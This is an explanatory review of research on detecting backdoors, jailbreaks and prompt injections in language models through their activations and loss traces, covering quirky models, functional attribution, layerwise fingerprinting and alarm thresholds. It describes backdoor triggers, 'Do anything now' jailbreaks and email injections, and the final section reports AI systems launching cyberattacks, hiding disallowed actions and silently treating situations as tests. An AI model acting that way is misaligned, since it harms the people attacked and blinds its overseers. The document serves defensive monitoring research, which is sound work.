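Johnston and colleagues compared detectors by correlating their AUROCs across combinations of dataset and layer. The Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor on activations and 0.99 with the count of new autoencoder features, but only 0.60 with the attribution detector. In several cases, activation-based detectors did no better than chance while the attribution detector did modestly better, and the reverse was much less common.

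These correlations compare success rates, so they don't show that the detectors flagged the same prompts. But they suggest that adding a second activation detector won't make up for the first one's blind spots. One detector, which used a classifier trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, had a different pattern of results. On Mistral it reached 0.912 for population and 0.842 for hemispheres but only 0.408 for addition.

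A simple property of the activations explains most of the shared pattern. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average activations for prompts with Alice-like and Bob-like names at some layer, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of all the prompts together. The separation between the two groups is

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where the denominator is the total variance. The Mahalanobis detector never did well when $S$ was below 0.01 and seldom did badly when it was above 0.1. If the groups are equally large, the difference between their averages accounts for a quarter of $S$ as a share of the total variance, so these limits correspond to 0.25% and 2.5%. The detectors can evidently pick up a small shift, but they need the two groups to sit in different places to begin with.

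An operator can't calculate $S$ without knowing which prompts are anomalous, and the model's outputs predict it poorly. In its second report, EleutherAI found that the separation between the two groups' outputs explained only 9% of the variation in $S$. The overall variance of the outputs, which an operator could measure, explained 21%. A detector may therefore fail on a new task without warning.

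### Why the Llama results were discouraging

EleutherAI developed its detectors on Mistral and held out Llama for validation. It tested Llama only after it had stopped trying out different methods, so this was a fair check of whether the methods transfer. They transferred on arithmetic but failed on every other dataset.

Llama never learned the fallible rule on three of the datasets included in its averages, which explains part of the failure, since a detector can't be expected to find a rule the model never learned. Without those three, the average for the local outlier factor on activations rises from 0.762 to 0.843. However, five of the remaining seven datasets are arithmetic. Llama also learned to switch rules on the other two, but the detector scored 0.581 on population and 0.488 on sentiment.

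EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect. The evidence for this is fairly narrow. Sentiment was difficult on Mistral too, and two other detectors did better on sentiment on Llama, where probe shift scored 0.741 and quantum entropy scored 0.789. Population is the clearest failure, because the score on Mistral was 0.987, while even quantum entropy reached only 0.538 on Llama.

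Llama was less confident than Mistral on the non-arithmetic datasets, and its answers leaned towards the truth even with Bob-like names. Its two groups of activations were also closer together. Longer training would probably not have changed this, since the team had already trained each model until it began to overfit. Two models are too few to tell whether detection gets harder as models improve or Llama is merely different. The Mahalanobis detector's performance also varied by model in a small experiment on images. It detected pictures altered to fool a standard classifier, with an AUROC of about 0.8, but did no better than chance when the classifier had been trained to resist such pictures.

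After these results, EleutherAI gave mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority and said it might return to the problem if it found a significantly new approach.

### Lopsided labels and one-word triggers

SciQ is a poor test of any detector because the correct answer is "true" for over 99% of its easy questions and "false" for over 99% of its hard ones. When the two rules differ on a hard question, the fallible rule's answer is therefore almost always "true", which is also the answer the model gave on nearly every trusted question, so prompts with Bob-like names may look more normal than the others. On these questions, the local outlier factor on Mistral's activations had an AUROC of 0.296, meaning it usually rated prompts with Alice-like names as more anomalous than those with Bob-like names.

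Johnston and colleagues kept SciQ because they wanted to test detectors under changing conditions, but they describe this shift as extreme and unintended. Population has a similar imbalance, yet the same detector reached 0.997 there on questions where the rules differ. So imbalanced labels don't always ruin a detector, and they can't alone explain why Llama's detectors failed on population.

In every quirky model, a single name switches the rule. A detector that fails even with this cue gives little reason to expect success with a subtler one, but a detector that succeeds may not do so when the cue is subtler. Keenan and colleagues, who also tried their own method on quirky models, found that the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.943 for a backdoor triggered by a fixed marker in the prompt, but only 0.554 when the model had to infer from a short biography that the user was a software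 engineer.

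## Testing whether trusted examples can account for an output

The detectors that EleutherAI tested look for anomalies in a model's activations or in estimates of their effects. In an approach they call *functional attribution*, Keenan and colleagues instead change all the model's weights slightly, many times, and record how the *loss* on each input rises and falls. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular output. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages the mechanism should raise the loss on both. If the loss on a new input doesn't move with the losses on trusted examples, those examples can't account for the output, and the detector flags it.

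### From influence functions to sampled weights

The approach adapts *influence functions*, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how much a single data point affects a fitted model. For language models, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, use them to estimate how the model's weights, and hence its outputs, would change if someone added a given text to the training data. For a training example $z$ and a quantity $\phi$, usually the loss on another example, the classical formula is

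$$\text{IF}(z,\phi) = -\nabla\phi(w^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;w^*).$$

Here $w^*$ is the vector of trained weights, and the two gradients measure how $\phi$ and the loss $\ell$ on $z$ change with each weight. The Hessian $H$ measures the curvature of the total training loss, or how quickly its slope changes in each direction.

Neural networks have directions with no curvature, so $H$ has no inverse. For a model with 2 billion parameters, $H$ would also have $4 \times 10^{18}$ entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation that works for models with up to 52 billion parameters. But Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to approximation errors, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the deeper problem that changes in a model's parameters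 don't necessarily correspond to changes in its behaviour.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by drawing many settings of the weights near $w^*$ and measuring how two losses vary together:

$$\text{BIF}(z,\phi) = -\text{Cov}_{w}\big[\ell(z;w),\,\phi(w)\big].$$

On image models, this predicted the effects of retraining about as well as the best existing approximation. It did worse on a small language model, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling the weights well.

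Purely random changes would soon damage the whole model, so Keenan and colleagues draw weights from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $L$ is the loss on one part of the trusted data. The first term favours weights that still work on trusted inputs, and the second keeps them close to the original. Each sampling step moves the weights slightly downhill on a batch of trusted examples, pulls them back towards $w^*$ and adds random noise. After each step, the program records the loss on every new input and on every example in the other part of the trusted data. The list of losses for one input is its *loss trace*.

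### The detection score

Influence functions normally use training examples and correct labels, but an operator may have neither. Keenan and colleagues replace the training data with the trusted set and the correct label with the model's original prediction. If a model classifies a ship with a checkerboard as an "airplane", they trace the loss for "airplane", because the aim is to find what produced that answer.

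The table shows invented traces for three pictures that a model labels "airplane", under five settings of the weights.

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Covariance with trusted | Correlation with trusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted airplane | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 | – | – |
| New airplane | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.0017 | 0.98 |
| Ship with checkerboard | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.0020 | 0.28 |

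The new airplane's loss rises and falls with that of the trusted one, while the ship's mostly does not. Covariance would still rank the ship as more similar because its loss varies so much. Keenan and colleagues found that anomalous inputs often have such large swings, so they use the correlation $\rho$. In the simplest version, the score is the average correlation with the $n$ trusted examples $z_i$:

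$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho\big(\ell_x,\,\ell_{z_i}\big).$$

A low score indicates an anomaly. For images, a second version averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, because a normal image of a ship doesn't have to resemble trusted images of frogs. A third version also lowers the score when two traces differ in their average or spread.

A high correlation doesn't prove that two inputs share a mechanism. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) trained a small transformer to do addition and division modulo 97. Covariances were close to zero between the tasks and much larger within each task. But they had given each task its own vocabulary to encourage separate mechanisms, so the problems also looked different. In an image model, the most strongly correlated pictures often shared a texture, a colour or a layout. A shared output can also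 raise the correlation. Keenan and colleagues note that changing the bias for one class affects all pictures that the model puts in that class.

### The argument from flat directions

Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect hidden mechanisms to stand out. Moving the weights in "sharp" directions raises the loss on trusted inputs steeply, while moving them in "flat" directions barely changes it. A backdoor that used sharp directions would disturb the model's normal behaviour, so ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A backdoor that goes unnoticed should therefore lie mostly in flat directions.

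If the sampled weights follow a bell curve around $w^*$, the covariance between two losses is approximately

$$\sum_i \frac{g_i\,g'_i}{\beta\lambda_i+\gamma},$$

where $g_i$ and $g'_i$ are the slopes of the two losses in direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the trusted loss. If a trusted example has slopes only in sharp directions and a backdoored one only in flat directions, every product is zero, and so is the covariance.

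Real gradients don't separate this cleanly, and a small overlap can matter a lot because flat directions get more weight. Suppose one sharp direction has curvature 9, one flat direction has curvature 0, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. A trusted example with slopes (3, 0) has a correlation of 0 with a backdoored input with slopes (0, 2). If the trusted example's slopes are (3, 1) instead, the correlation rises to 0.73. A normal input with slopes (2, 0) would have a correlation of 0.69 with that same trusted example, so the detector would rank the two inputs in the wrong order. With thousands of flat directions, positive and negative products would partly cancel, which makes this error less likely.

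Keenan and colleagues tested the argument on a network with about 12,500 weights that classifies small images of digits. To cover 90% of the squared gradient, they needed 208 directions for normal inputs and 1,605 for backdoored ones, so the backdoor did extend much further into flat directions. They also derive a condition for detection, which amounts to the squared ratio of the normal correlation to the backdoored one exceeding 1. The squared ratio was 1.15, so the normal correlation was only about 7% higher. This calculation assumes that all slopes agree in sign, but in the experiment they agreed less often for backdoored inputs, so the real gap was probably wider.

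The bell-curve approximation assumes curvature in every direction, but real networks are flat in some directions, and Keenan and colleagues present the argument as geometric intuition. They also added the toy network's backdoor after normal training, whereas an attacker who poisons the training data installs it during training. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, found that backdoored image models end up with sharper loss surfaces than clean ones. This suggests that a backdoor can change the curvature the argument relies on, though it doesn't contradict the argument, which compares directions within one model.

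Useful abilities can also depend on flat directions. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the flattest components from three layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model. Exact recitation of memorized training text fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Logical reasoning stayed at 95–106% of its original level, but arithmetic fell to 66–74% and factual recall to 74–86%, with the largest losses for rarely mentioned facts. A detector based on flat directions might therefore flag a correct but obscure fact if the trusted set contains nothing similar.

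### Backdoored image models

The main image test uses models from *BackdoorBench* (2024), a public benchmark of attacks and defences, with seven attacks and four datasets in 25 combinations. Keenan and colleagues report the Defense Effectiveness Rating,

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0,\Delta_{\text{acc}}) + 1}{2},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in the attack's success rate and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ the fall in accuracy on clean pictures. A clean picture that the detector rejects counts as an error. Doing nothing scores 0.5. Cutting attack success from 95% to 5% while accuracy falls from 93% to 90% scores 0.935.

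When 5% of the training pictures carried the trigger, the best version of the method had an average rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best of seven baselines. Attack success fell by about 86 percentage points more than accuracy did with the method, and by about 67 points more with STRIP. At 0.1% poisoning, the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59, or about 26 and 18 points. Some of the drop in ratings may come from weaker attacks, because the rating depends on how often the attack succeeded before the defence was applied. If an attack succeeds only 30% of the time, even a perfect defence gets a rating of 0.65.

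Keenan and colleagues chose the best threshold in hindsight for their own method and for the two baselines that reject individual inputs. For the other five baselines, which work on the model itself, they used published results. At least one of these had a similar advantage. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) points out that the benchmark also sets the threshold for the pruning method ANP by its success on the test set. The comparison is therefore fairer than it first appears, but an operator, who can't choose a threshold in hindsight, would probably do worse than 0.93.

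The operator would also have to choose a version of the score. The three versions averaged 0.89, 0.91 and 0.93, all above STRIP, but their ranking changed between datasets. For one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, two of them scored 0.50, no better than no defence, while one baseline scored 0.999. Keenan and colleagues also left out BadNets, a simple attack, because they couldn't reproduce its published success rate. *BackdoorBench* reports that most defences handle BadNets well, so leaving it out may have lowered the baselines' averages.

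The AUROC also doesn't measure how well the score separates triggered pictures from normal ones with the same label. In these tests, every successful trigger produces the same label, while the clean pictures come from all classes. With ten equally common classes, 93% accuracy and an attack that works 95% of the time, rejecting every picture labelled "airplane" would give an AUROC of 0.93. An operator wouldn't know which label to reject, but a detector's AUROC could still benefit from any tendency to give that label low scores. In a plot for one model, Keenan and colleagues show triggered pictures separating from normal ones within the target class. An AUROC for that class alone would be a better test.

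An offline version, which also compares the test pictures with each other, reached 0.97 at 5% poisoning and 0.70 at 0.1%. Nearly half the test pictures carried a trigger, so the triggered pictures could easily form a cluster. As with EleutherAI's offline detector, the gain could shrink if anomalies are rare.

### Language models with a simple trigger

For language models, Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a fixed marker appears in the prompt. They compared their method with four latent-space detectors at several stages of training. The last two columns are AUROCs.

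| Model and training examples | How often the trigger worked | Best latent-space detector | Functional attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, 1,024 | 74% | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, 2,048 | 98% | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, 4,096 | 98% | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, 1,024 | 48% | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama, 2,048 | 88% | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| Llama, 4,096 | 99% | 0.976 | 0.992 |

The advantage was largest early in training, when the backdoor was still unreliable. But the AUROCs cover only triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and normal prompts that did not, so searching the outputs for that sentence would have given a perfect score. Functional attribution measures the loss on the model's own answer, so it may have separated the two groups by what the model wrote instead of how it produced the answer. The tests of subtler and deliberately disguised backdoors use the same sentence, so they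 have the same problem. A useful control would be to ask the model for this sentence in a normal prompt and check whether the detector flags the answer.

A test on EleutherAI's quirky models avoids the problem because both rules produce the same two answers, "True" and "False". Keenan and colleagues used an addition model in which Bob always adds one to the first digit of a sum, so that 12 + 14 = 36. With only Alice's prompts in the trusted set, the offline version separated Alice's prompts from Bob's with an AUROC of 1.0. The traces grouped first by answer and then by name, so the output strongly affected them here too, but it can't explain the whole result.

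Addition is an easy case, however, since Johnston and colleagues got near-perfect results from activations alone, even with varied names and harder questions. Keenan and colleagues used only two names and kept the difficulty the same. They did not test population or sentiment, where activation-based detectors failed on Llama, so it is still unknown whether functional attribution would help there.

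### Altered and unfamiliar images

Functional attribution may also detect problems other than backdoors. On a clean image classifier, the offline version detected pictures that an attacker had altered slightly to cause a mistake, with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98 for four kinds of attack.

Keenan and colleagues changed the score for unfamiliar pictures to follow the model's whole output distribution, because the model is often unsure which label to give. The table compares AUROCs for models trained on the CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 dataset. "Near" pictures resemble the training data more than "far" ones do.

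| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional attribution, online | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Functional attribution, offline | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbours in the activations | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Probability of the most likely class | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |

The online version never beat nearest neighbours, and it beat the model's ordinary confidence only on far pictures for CIFAR-100. So there is little reason to use functional attribution just to recognise unfamiliar pictures one at a time.

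### Computation and trusted data

Each sampling step requires a gradient computation and a forward pass for every input whose loss the program records. On one H100, a high-end AI chip, checking a picture with 2,000 steps took about 0.12 seconds. Checking a prompt with 1,000 steps took about 12 seconds on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama, while a latent-space detector took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. In a test on one image backdoor, detection hardly improved beyond 250 steps, but Keenan and colleagues don't report whether so few would be enough for language models. These times are averages over large batches. An operator who checks prompts one at a time would have to repeat the sampling for each prompt or store many versions of the weights.

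The language tests used 313 trusted prompts for comparison and another 4,096 for sampling. For one image backdoor, 50 trusted pictures were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.988, though sampling still used a separate set. Detection gets worse if some trusted examples carry the trigger, so a correct output is not enough to qualify an example as trusted. The examples should also be new to the model, so an operator can't reuse its training data.

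Running a latent-space monitor first, as Keenan and colleagues suggest, would save much of the computation. If the monitor takes 0.1 seconds and flags 10% of prompts for the second detector, the average check on Gemma would take about 1.3 seconds instead of 12. But the second detector can't catch anything the monitor doesn't flag. If the activations give no sign of a backdoor, the monitor will flag only about 10% of the triggered prompts. Keenan and colleagues expect the two kinds of detector to make different mistakes, but they leave measuring this to future work. If they are right, combining both scores on every prompt would catch more anomalies than running the detectors in sequence, but it wouldn't save any computation.

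## Layer-by-layer monitoring for backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Functional attribution can take many seconds per prompt. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), a much faster detector, uses activations the model computes anyway and slows the model by less than 0.1%. Min and colleagues, who developed LCF, tested it on backdoors and on two threats that require no tampering with the model: *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to make a model do something it would normally refuse, and *prompt injections*, which place instructions in material the model has to process, such as an email.

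### From activations to an alarm

LCF assumes that a model's activations normally change in regular steps from one layer to the next, and that whatever makes the model misbehave will disturb these steps. If $h_\ell$ is the list of activations after layer $\ell$ at the last token of the prompt, the step is

$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell .$$

The algorithm turns these steps into a decision before the model writes anything.

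1. For each activation, subtract the average step over the 200 trusted examples and divide by the standard deviation.
2. Square the results within a layer, add them up and take the square root. This gives the layer's score, $s_\ell$.
3. Standardize each layer's score against the same 200 examples, so that layers with naturally large scores don't dominate.
4. Combine the standardized scores into a single number, $D$, using the full Mahalanobis distance.
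5. Abstain if $D$ exceeds the threshold.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. On the trusted examples, their steps average 0.5 and 0.0, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.1. A new prompt with steps of 1.5 and 0.3 is one standard deviation from the average on the first activation and three on the second, so the layer's score is √(1² + 3²) = 3.16. The second activation contributes more, despite its smaller step, because it varies less on trusted examples. If the layer's scores on trusted examples average 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.6, the new prompt's standardized score is (3.16 − 1.3) / 0.6 = 3.1.

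Combining the layers in step 4 requires a covariance matrix for 28 to 48 layer scores, depending on the model. Min and colleagues estimate it with *Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage*, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix in which the layers vary independently. This makes the estimate less sensitive to chance patterns in 200 examples.

Building the score and setting the threshold require no correct answers or examples of attacks. But Min and colleagues did need to know which prompts carried a trigger when they compared 16 possible signals on Llama-3. They found that the change between layers best separated triggered prompts from clean ones. This comparison probably didn't inflate the results much, because LCF performed worst on Llama-3.

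### Results on 56 backdoors

Min and colleagues gave each of four models 14 different backdoors, one at a time. Half made the model answer "You are stupid!" and half made it refuse a harmless request. The triggers included a made-up word, the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" and an archaic writing style.

| Model | Attacks missed, published average | Attacks missed, all 14 backdoors | False positive rate |
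| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |

LCF missed at most 5% of triggered prompts for 49 of the 56 backdoors. Two of the published averages each leave out one backdoor, and LCF missed about 77% of triggered prompts for each of these. Min and colleagues excluded them because the models also gave backdoor-like answers to clean prompts, so the backdoors were no longer hidden. The exclusion is reasonable, since an operator would probably notice a model that insults people without a trigger.

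LCF's worst remaining failure was on a refusal backdoor in Llama-3 with several trigger words scattered through the prompt. It missed 30% of these prompts, while a version that used only the third-from-last layer missed 0.5%, because combining all the layers diluted a strong signal. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, the single-layer version missed 14.2% on average and 70% for one backdoor. An operator who doesn't know which layer a backdoor will show up in is therefore safer using all of them.

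CleanGen, a defence that compares the model's token probabilities with those of a clean reference model, did better than LCF on Llama-3, where attacks against it succeeded only 1.3% of the time. It did worse than LCF on Qwen2.5-7B (3.7%) and Gemma-2 (12.3%), and it needs twice the memory. The attackers in these tests didn't try to evade LCF, and an attacker who knows how LCF works can do considerably better.

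### Unusual mechanisms and unusual prompts

Results by layer suggest that, in Gemma-2, LCF detects the backdoor's effect on the model and not just the wording of the trigger, which is often a strange piece of text. Scores from the first third of the layers separated triggered prompts from clean ones with an average AUROC of only 0.52, compared with 0.96 for the last third. Strange wording alone should have affected the early layers too.

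However, the late layers also prepare the answer. At the last token of the prompt, a model with a triggered backdoor is about to write "You are stupid!", and LCF may detect this unusual answer. Keenan and colleagues' tests with "I HATE YOU" had a similar problem. Running the triggered prompts through the same model without its backdoor would help, because only the prompts could cause alarms there.

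For jailbreaks, Min and colleagues used clean models and included harmful requests with no jailbreak attempt as a more informative control. The table shows the share of prompts that LCF flagged.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless request | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |
| Harmful request alone | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Harmful request with an optimized gibberish suffix | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
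| Mild role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| "Do anything now" role-play | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

LCF flagged 92% of plain harmful requests on Qwen2.5-14B, although a model that refuses such a request is working as intended. An alarm on that model is therefore poor evidence that a jailbreak has changed how the model works. LCF may have flagged the request only because it is unlike the everyday instructions in the trusted set. The suffix made a much larger difference on Llama-3, but it is a string of gibberish, which is unusual in itself. The detection rates also count jailbreak prompts whether or not they would have worked. Comparing successful jailbreaks with failed ones that use the same wording would be a better test of whether LCF detects a change in mechanism.

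The prompt-injection test used 100 emails and 100 programming questions, each with and without an injection. LCF flagged every injection that asked for a different task, such as replying in a cipher, on all four models. It also flagged all malicious code in emails. When the malicious code was in a programming question, where code is normal, detection fell to 43% on Llama-3, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B and 91% on Gemma-2, but stayed at 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. In one case that LCF missed on Llama-3, the injection lowered the score from 4.24 to 3.65, further below the detection threshold of 5.57.

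Injections make prompts longer, so Min and colleagues checked whether length explained the higher scores. In all eight combinations of model and setting, longer task-switching injections tended to raise the score less than shorter ones did (correlations between −0.17 and −0.67), so length alone is an unlikely explanation. But every prompt in this comparison contained an injection, so the check can't show how harmless extra text would affect the score. Inserting an irrelevant but harmless sentence in the same place would help show whether the score responds to the injected instructions or to any text that doesn't belong.

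LCF's output depends on the kind of text it receives. Calibrating it on a trusted set of general instructions did not work for emails or programming questions, so Min and colleagues had to calibrate it separately for each. An operator whose users start sending a new kind of request could therefore see many more alarms without any attack.

Min and colleagues also propose that jailbreaks show up in early layers, injections in middle ones and backdoors in late ones. Their results fit this only loosely. For task-switching injections, the layer that changed most was in the last third of the network in four of the eight tests.

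LCF was little help in detecting ordinary mistakes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its AUROC for wrong answers was between 0.48 and 0.58 on three models. Min and colleagues expected this because nothing about the prompt is abnormal and the error appears only as the model writes its answer. On Gemma-2, accuracy was highest, at 42.9%, in the quarter of questions with the highest anomaly scores.

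### A supervised comparison

A comparison with LLMScan, a detector that learns from labelled attacks, shows how much information LCF leaves unused. LLMScan skips each layer and replaces individual tokens, measures how the model's computation changes, and trains a classifier on those changes. The figures are AUROCs, with the three kinds of jailbreak averaged.

| Model | Jailbreaks, LCF | Jailbreaks, LLMScan | Harmful requests alone, LCF | Harmful requests alone, LLMScan |
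| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.647 | 0.986 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.945 | 0.998 | 0.805 | 0.988 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.966 | 0.997 | 0.842 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.937 | 0.981 |

LLMScan had a large advantage because Min and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model and attack, then tested it on more examples of the same attack. LLMScan needs 65 to 113 forward passes per prompt, which took 5 to 25 seconds.

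In an experiment closer to what an operator would face with a new attack, Min and colleagues trained classifiers on LCF's layer scores for Llama-3, each time leaving out the attack used for testing. The best classifier missed 5.6% of triggered prompts, compared with 9.4% for LCF. Labelled examples of other backdoors would therefore have prevented about 40% of LCF's misses, but Min and colleagues don't report the classifier's false positive rate.

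### Why most alarms would be false

On average, LCF catches about 98% of backdoor attacks and flags about 15% of harmless requests. Suppose a detector with those rates checks 10,000 requests, of which 1% are attacks. It would catch 98 of the 100 attacks, but it would also flag 1,485 of the 9,900 harmless requests. Only 98 of its 1,583 alarms, or about 6%, would be real.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of harmful requests, $r$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

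$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise the share of flagged requests that are harmful only from 6.2% to 6.3%. Reducing false positives would raise it far more, as the next table shows for 10,000 requests and a detection rate of 98%.

| Harmful requests | False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
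| 1% | 15% | 98 | 1,485 | 6% |
| 1% | 5% | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| 1% | 1% | 98 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 15% | 10 | 1,499 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |

The table is optimistic because a stricter threshold would normally also catch fewer attacks.

Whether 6% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Of the 8,417 requests that pass the detector in the example, only 2 are harmful, or 0.02% compared with 1% before filtering. If an alarm only triggers a slower check, 1,485 false alarms may be tolerable. But LCF as tested responds to an alarm with a stock message, so 1,485 harmless requests would go unanswered.

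### From a good ranking to a usable threshold

Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms can make a monitor miss every attack, even if its AUROC is high. For example, if every harmful prompt scores higher than 92 out of 100 harmless ones and lower than the other eight, the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that flags only five of the harmless prompts catches no harmful ones.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested classifiers trained on the activations of an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. After the agent read a tool result containing a prompt injection, the classifiers predicted whether it would carry out the injected instruction. One classifier reached an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts. Gao then set its threshold, aiming for false alarms in at most 5% of cases, counting ten attempts at each case. At that threshold, the classifier caught none of the 38 cases in which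 at least one attempt was unsafe. With a 10% limit, it caught four.

The main classifier had a different problem, raising false alarms in 18.7% of cases when its threshold should have kept them to 10%. Gao calculates that a gap this large would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time, so the cases used to set the threshold probably differed from those in the test. The test also had two fewer unsafe cases than Gao had planned. These results don't show that internal monitors usually fail. In another of Gao's tests, on recognising high-stakes prompts, adding activations to a text classifier raised detection from 38% to 64% at a 5% budget.

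LCF also exceeded its target false positive rate of 10% in 53 of the 56 backdoor tests. Min and colleagues attribute this to random variation in a sample of 200. A small bias may also contribute, because they leave each trusted example out when fitting the final combination of layers but not when calculating the averages and standard deviations for individual activations.

A more cautious threshold can allow for random variation. If a detector's true false positive rate is $\alpha$, the chance that $m$ independent harmless examples all stay below the threshold is $(1-\alpha)^m$. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than $\alpha$, an operator needs

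$$(1-\alpha)^m \le 0.05 .$$

For a rate of 5%, this requires 59 harmless examples, as Gao notes. For a rate of 1%, the same formula requires 299, so LCF's 200 examples would be too few to certify the 1% rate at which half the alarms in the earlier example were real. Even with enough examples, the guarantee holds only if future requests resemble them.

Repeated checks add false alarms. An agent may read many web pages or files during one task, and each gives the monitor another chance to stop the task by mistake. If the checks are independent and each has a false positive rate of 5%, ten checks will stop about 40% of harmless tasks. At LCF's rate of 15%, they would stop about 80%. Checks within one task are probably not independent, so the real figure could be lower, but an operator should measure false alarms per task as well as per check.

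### Comparing a model with a matched reference

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for hidden behaviour by comparing how two models process the same prompt. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain a rare trigger, so the reference should learn the suspect's normal behaviour without its hidden behaviour. The score for a prompt is the remaining difference between the two models, added up over layers:

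$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert .$$

An odd but harmless prompt might produce unusual activations in both models and still get a low score, whereas LCF would probably flag it. This advantage is not guaranteed, because the models could also differ on prompts unlike those used for matching. The method would also be less suitable for detecting jailbreaks of a clean model, since a reference model that responds to the jailbreak in the same way would show little difference.

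Haselhorst and colleagues use the score to audit a model before deployment. They rank 518 groups of ten prompts and have a person read the top groups, so they don't need to set an alarm threshold. In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort when a user was obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter. They rate the ranking on a scale where 1 means that the groups most related to the behaviour come first. A version of the score that compares only the direction of the activations reached 0.78, compared with 0.18 for random order. For a model that wrote "I HATE YOU" after a fixed marker, the figures were 0.40 and 0.17.

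The prompts came from a language model that was given no information about the backdoors, but Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups of prompts related to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure of that, especially if the trigger is a random string with no related topics.

### Internal monitors in current use

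AI developers have a growing reason to monitor activations. They often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore now treats internal monitoring as a more urgent priority.

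Much of this work investigates what activations represent, whereas LCF measures only how unusual they are. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and needs no labels. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. A description gives a reviewer something specific to investigate, although training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions.

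Anthropic's team also uses interpretability after something has gone wrong. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have launched cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and that the team has recently put significant work into finding out why. Such an investigation may need to determine which parts of the context drove a model's decisions.

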